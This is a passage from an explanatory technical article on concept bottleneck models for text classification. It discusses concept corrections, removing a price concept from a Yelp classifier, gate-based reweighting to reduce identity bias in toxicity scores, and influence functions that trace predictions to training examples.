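| AG News | 90.6 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 91.7 | 91.8 |
| Movie genres | 92.7 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

Four corrections remove about 13% of the errors on AG News and 18% on the movie genres. The first correction accounts for more than half of the gain on both datasets. The remaining errors may come from uncorrected concepts, concepts missing from the list, or the head.

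These gains assume that someone supplies the correct concept values. The concept labels in this comparison came from the language model Gemma, so the "correct" values were presumably Gemma's and not an expert's. If each correction means checking one concept in every text, 1,000 news articles require 4,000 judgements to fix a net 12 predictions. Checking only the texts with uncertain concept scores would reduce the work. But anyone who reads a news article closely enough to judge its concepts could usually name its topic directly. Corrections therefore make more sense where the concepts are easier to judge than the label. Correcting a concept can also lower accuracy if its original score leaked useful information about the label.

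Concept scores can help locate an error even when correcting them by hand isn't worth the effort. Bhan and colleagues used an automated attack that changed the word "stock" to "man" in a business story, which made the classifier predict "Sport". The main concept behind the prediction changed from "Financial terms related to money" to "Acronyms and initials". Since "man" is not an acronym, the mistake was in the concept layer, and retraining only the head would not fix it.

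### Removing "overpriced" from a Yelp classifier

Whether something is overpriced depends on the person and place, so someone might want a review classifier to ignore that concept. Sun and colleagues tried this with CB-LLM by removing the concept "overpriced" from a classifier trained on Yelp Polarity. Setting the concept unit's score to zero for every text, or setting its weights to zero, removes exactly the concept's contribution to the logits.

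In one review, a customer enjoyed the lobster tails but complained about the price, and the model predicted "negative". Removing the concept "overpriced" changed the prediction to "positive", because "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" then outweighed the remaining concepts. Suppose "overpriced" had contributed −1.2 to the logit for "positive" and everything else +0.5. Removing it would raise the logit from −0.7 to +0.5. If the review had also complained about rude staff, and everything else had contributed −0.3, the prediction would have stayed negative even without "overpriced".

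Across the test set, 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. Sun and colleagues then checked these reviews with a separate model trained to detect whether one text implies another. It classified 2,162 of them, or 79%, as strongly implying "overpriced".

The unit was decisive for the 2,726 predictions that changed, since nothing else in the model was altered. The 79% suggests that the unit usually responds to complaints about price, as its name implies, but the strength of this evidence depends on how common such complaints are in other negative reviews. If the same test found "overpriced" in 20% of the reviews that stayed negative, the unit would be quite selective, but at 70% the result would mean little. Sun and colleagues do not report this share. In the 564 reviews where the separate model did not find the concept, it may have missed it, or the unit may have responded to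 something else, such as a generally negative tone.

Removing the concept probably also made the classifier less accurate. The version of CB-LLM with 98.1% accuracy misclassifies about 740 of the 38,000 test reviews. If Sun and colleagues edited that version, at most 740 of the 2,726 changed predictions could have corrected an error, and the other 2,000 or so must have introduced one, lowering accuracy by at least three points. This need not count against the edit, because the Yelp labels partly reflect reviewers' opinions of the price. The edited model is supposed to predict how positive a review would be if price did not matter, and the dataset has no labels for that.

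### Checking that the information is gone

Removing one concept may not stop the classifier from using price, because the encoder is unchanged and the head still uses the other 247 concept scores. If the list included "poor value for money", that unit would probably respond to many of the same reviews. CB-LLM's training targets also depend on the class label, so even a unit for rude staff may respond partly to the negative tone of a price complaint. If the classifier still labels a review negative after the removal, the prediction alone doesn't show whether the reviewer had other complaints or whether price still affects the prediction through another unit.

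Pairs of reviews that differ in only one respect, like those Abraham and colleagues built for CEBaB, would provide a better test. After removing the service concept from a classifier trained on CEBaB, one could compare its predictions for each pair of reviews that differ only in how they describe the service. If the classifier now ignored service, the two predictions would match, and any remaining difference would measure how much information about service still affects its predictions. Yelp Polarity has no such pairs, so someone would have to write versions of its reviews without the price complaints.

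A quicker check is to train a small classifier to detect price complaints from the remaining 247 scores. If it succeeds, the information is still available to the head, although the head may not use it.

Refitting the head after removing a concept could also undo the edit. When two concepts have nearly the same scores, a sparse head may keep only one of them. If it kept "overpriced" and gave "poor value for money" a weight of zero, refitting without "overpriced" could move the weight to "poor value for money". Removing a topic reliably therefore requires finding all the concepts that carry information about it.

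### Learning new weights to reduce bias

Sometimes no single concept causes the unwanted behaviour. Because toxic comments often mention identity groups, a classifier can learn to treat the word "Muslim" or "gay" as evidence of toxicity. Ranjbar and colleagues expected their concept dimensions to pick up this pattern too, and tested whether they could reduce it by reweighting the dimensions of a trained toxicity classifier.

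They froze the encoder, the adapters, the layer weights and the head, and learned only a gate g for each dimension and label, plus a small offset for each label:

oₖ = Σⱼ gₖⱼwₖⱼcₖⱼ + bₖ + Δbₖ.

Here cₖⱼ is the value of dimension j for label k after combining the layers. If a dimension has a value of 0.8 and a weight of 2, a gate of 0.5 reduces its contribution from 1.6 to 0.8. With 40 dimensions and seven labels, there are only 280 gates and seven offsets to learn.

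The gates start close to 1, and a penalty limits how far they move. They are trained to preserve the original predictions, reduce false alarms on comments that mention identity groups, and make predictions change less when one identity term replaces another. Nobody chose the dimensions by hand, and training did not use their names. Each gate rescales the same numbered dimension at every layer, so it can't target a concept at one layer alone.

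The table shows the results for the main toxicity label.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the logit after an identity swap | 0.448 | 0.236 |
| F1 | 0.708 | 0.698 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.895 | 0.892 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.970 | 0.951 |

The first measure is the average size of the change in the logit when a different identity term replaces the one in a comment. The edit reduces this average from 0.448 to 0.236, nearly halving the model's sensitivity to the choice of term. If a comment's toxicity probability is 50%, an upward change of 0.448 raises it to 61%, while a change of 0.236 raises it to 56%.

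Part of this reduction could come from smaller logits. Setting every gate to 0.5, for example, would halve each change without making identity terms less important relative to other evidence. But Ranjbar and colleagues found that consistency between the original and altered comments rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, which suggests that the edit did more than shrink the logits.

Each AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The three versions differ in which comments mention the identity group:

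- **Subgroup AUC:** both comments mention it.
- **BPSN AUC** ("background positive, subgroup negative"): only the harmless comment mentions it. A low value means that harmless comments about the group often get high toxicity scores.
- **BNSP AUC** ("background negative, subgroup positive"): only the toxic comment mentions it. A low value means that toxic comments about the group often get low scores.

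After the edit, the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 9.6% to 6.6% by the BPSN measure but rose from 3.0% to 4.9% by the BNSP measure. This would happen if the gates mainly lowered the scores of all comments that mention identity groups. Harmless comments about a group would then rank correctly more often, and toxic ones less often. The order of comments within the group would stay the same, and the subgroup AUC hardly changed. The edit seems to exchange one kind of error for another, without making the classifier better at recognising toxicity in comments about these groups. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a moderator worries more about silencing harmless comments or missing attacks.

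Ranjbar and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and do not claim to have eliminated bias. They compared the gated model only with its unedited version. Learning similar gates for the hidden representation of an ordinary classifier might work just as well. The experiment therefore shows that reweighting concepts can change this behaviour, but not that changing it requires concepts.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

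A wrong concept score may come from mislabelled training examples, and correcting those could fix the same error in many texts. Retraining the model without an example would show how that example affects a prediction, but testing each of 1,755 restaurant reviews this way would take 1,755 training runs. Influence functions avoid this retraining by estimating how the model's parameters, and therefore its predictions, would respond to a tiny increase in one training example's weight (*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, 2025).

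Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CLIF*, applied this method to concept bottlenecks trained on CEBaB and Yelp reviews. Apart from a sign convention, the influence of a training example on a test example is

∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train).

∇L is the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss for an example changes with each parameter. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. If a model has one parameter, the gradients are 2 for the test review and 0.5 for the training review, and H is 100, the influence is 2 × 0.5/100 = 0.01. Increasing the training review's weight by a small amount ε lowers the test loss by 0.01ε, so the training review is helpful.

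For a test review that complained about loud music and dim lighting, the most influential training review complained about blaring music and having to read by flashlight. For a test review about salty pasta and overcooked steak, the most influential training review was about oversalted risotto and dry chicken. These matches make sense, but a simple search for similar texts might have found them too.

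Sun, Xu and colleagues also gave obviously wrong labels to 100 randomly chosen examples. On CEBaB, this lowered BERT's accuracy from 71.3% to 68.8%, and setting the weights of these examples to zero restored it to 71.3%. With a Llama model on Yelp, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.0% and recovered to 85.1%. They conclude that influence functions can find misleading examples, but they already knew which 100 examples they had mislabelled, so the recovery shows only that removing bad labels helps. A direct test would rank all the training examples by influence and count how many of the 100 appear among the 100 most harmful. On CEBaB, a random ranking would place about six there.

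The influence scores may also be unreliable, because changing the label of the most helpful CEBaB example lowered its influence only from 37.8 to 37.4. The example should have become harmful unless the new label was close to the old one.

The recovery supposedly required no retraining, but Sun, Xu and colleagues do not explain how they updated the model. Changing an example's weight in the loss does not affect a trained model unless its parameters are then updated. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) makes this update with influence functions, which approximate the parameters that would result from editing concept labels, concepts or training examples. Such estimates require caution for neural networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) interprets influence as the trained model's response to giving an example more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of the effect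 of retraining without it.

*CLIF* also defines an influence score for each concept as the product of two factors. The first is the change in the prediction per unit of the concept score, which for a linear head is the concept's weight. The second depends on the text but is the same for every concept. For any one text, the score therefore ranks the concepts in the same order as their weights, which are already visible in the head.

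*Concept Influence* (2026) connects concepts with training data more informatively, using the gradient of a concept's activation instead of the gradient of the test loss to find which training examples affect that activation. In a bottleneck, this could help explain why a review scored high for "overpriced". If the most influential examples were complaints about rude staff, the concept layer would have learned the concept incorrectly, and correcting those examples' concept labels would be a better remedy than changing the head.
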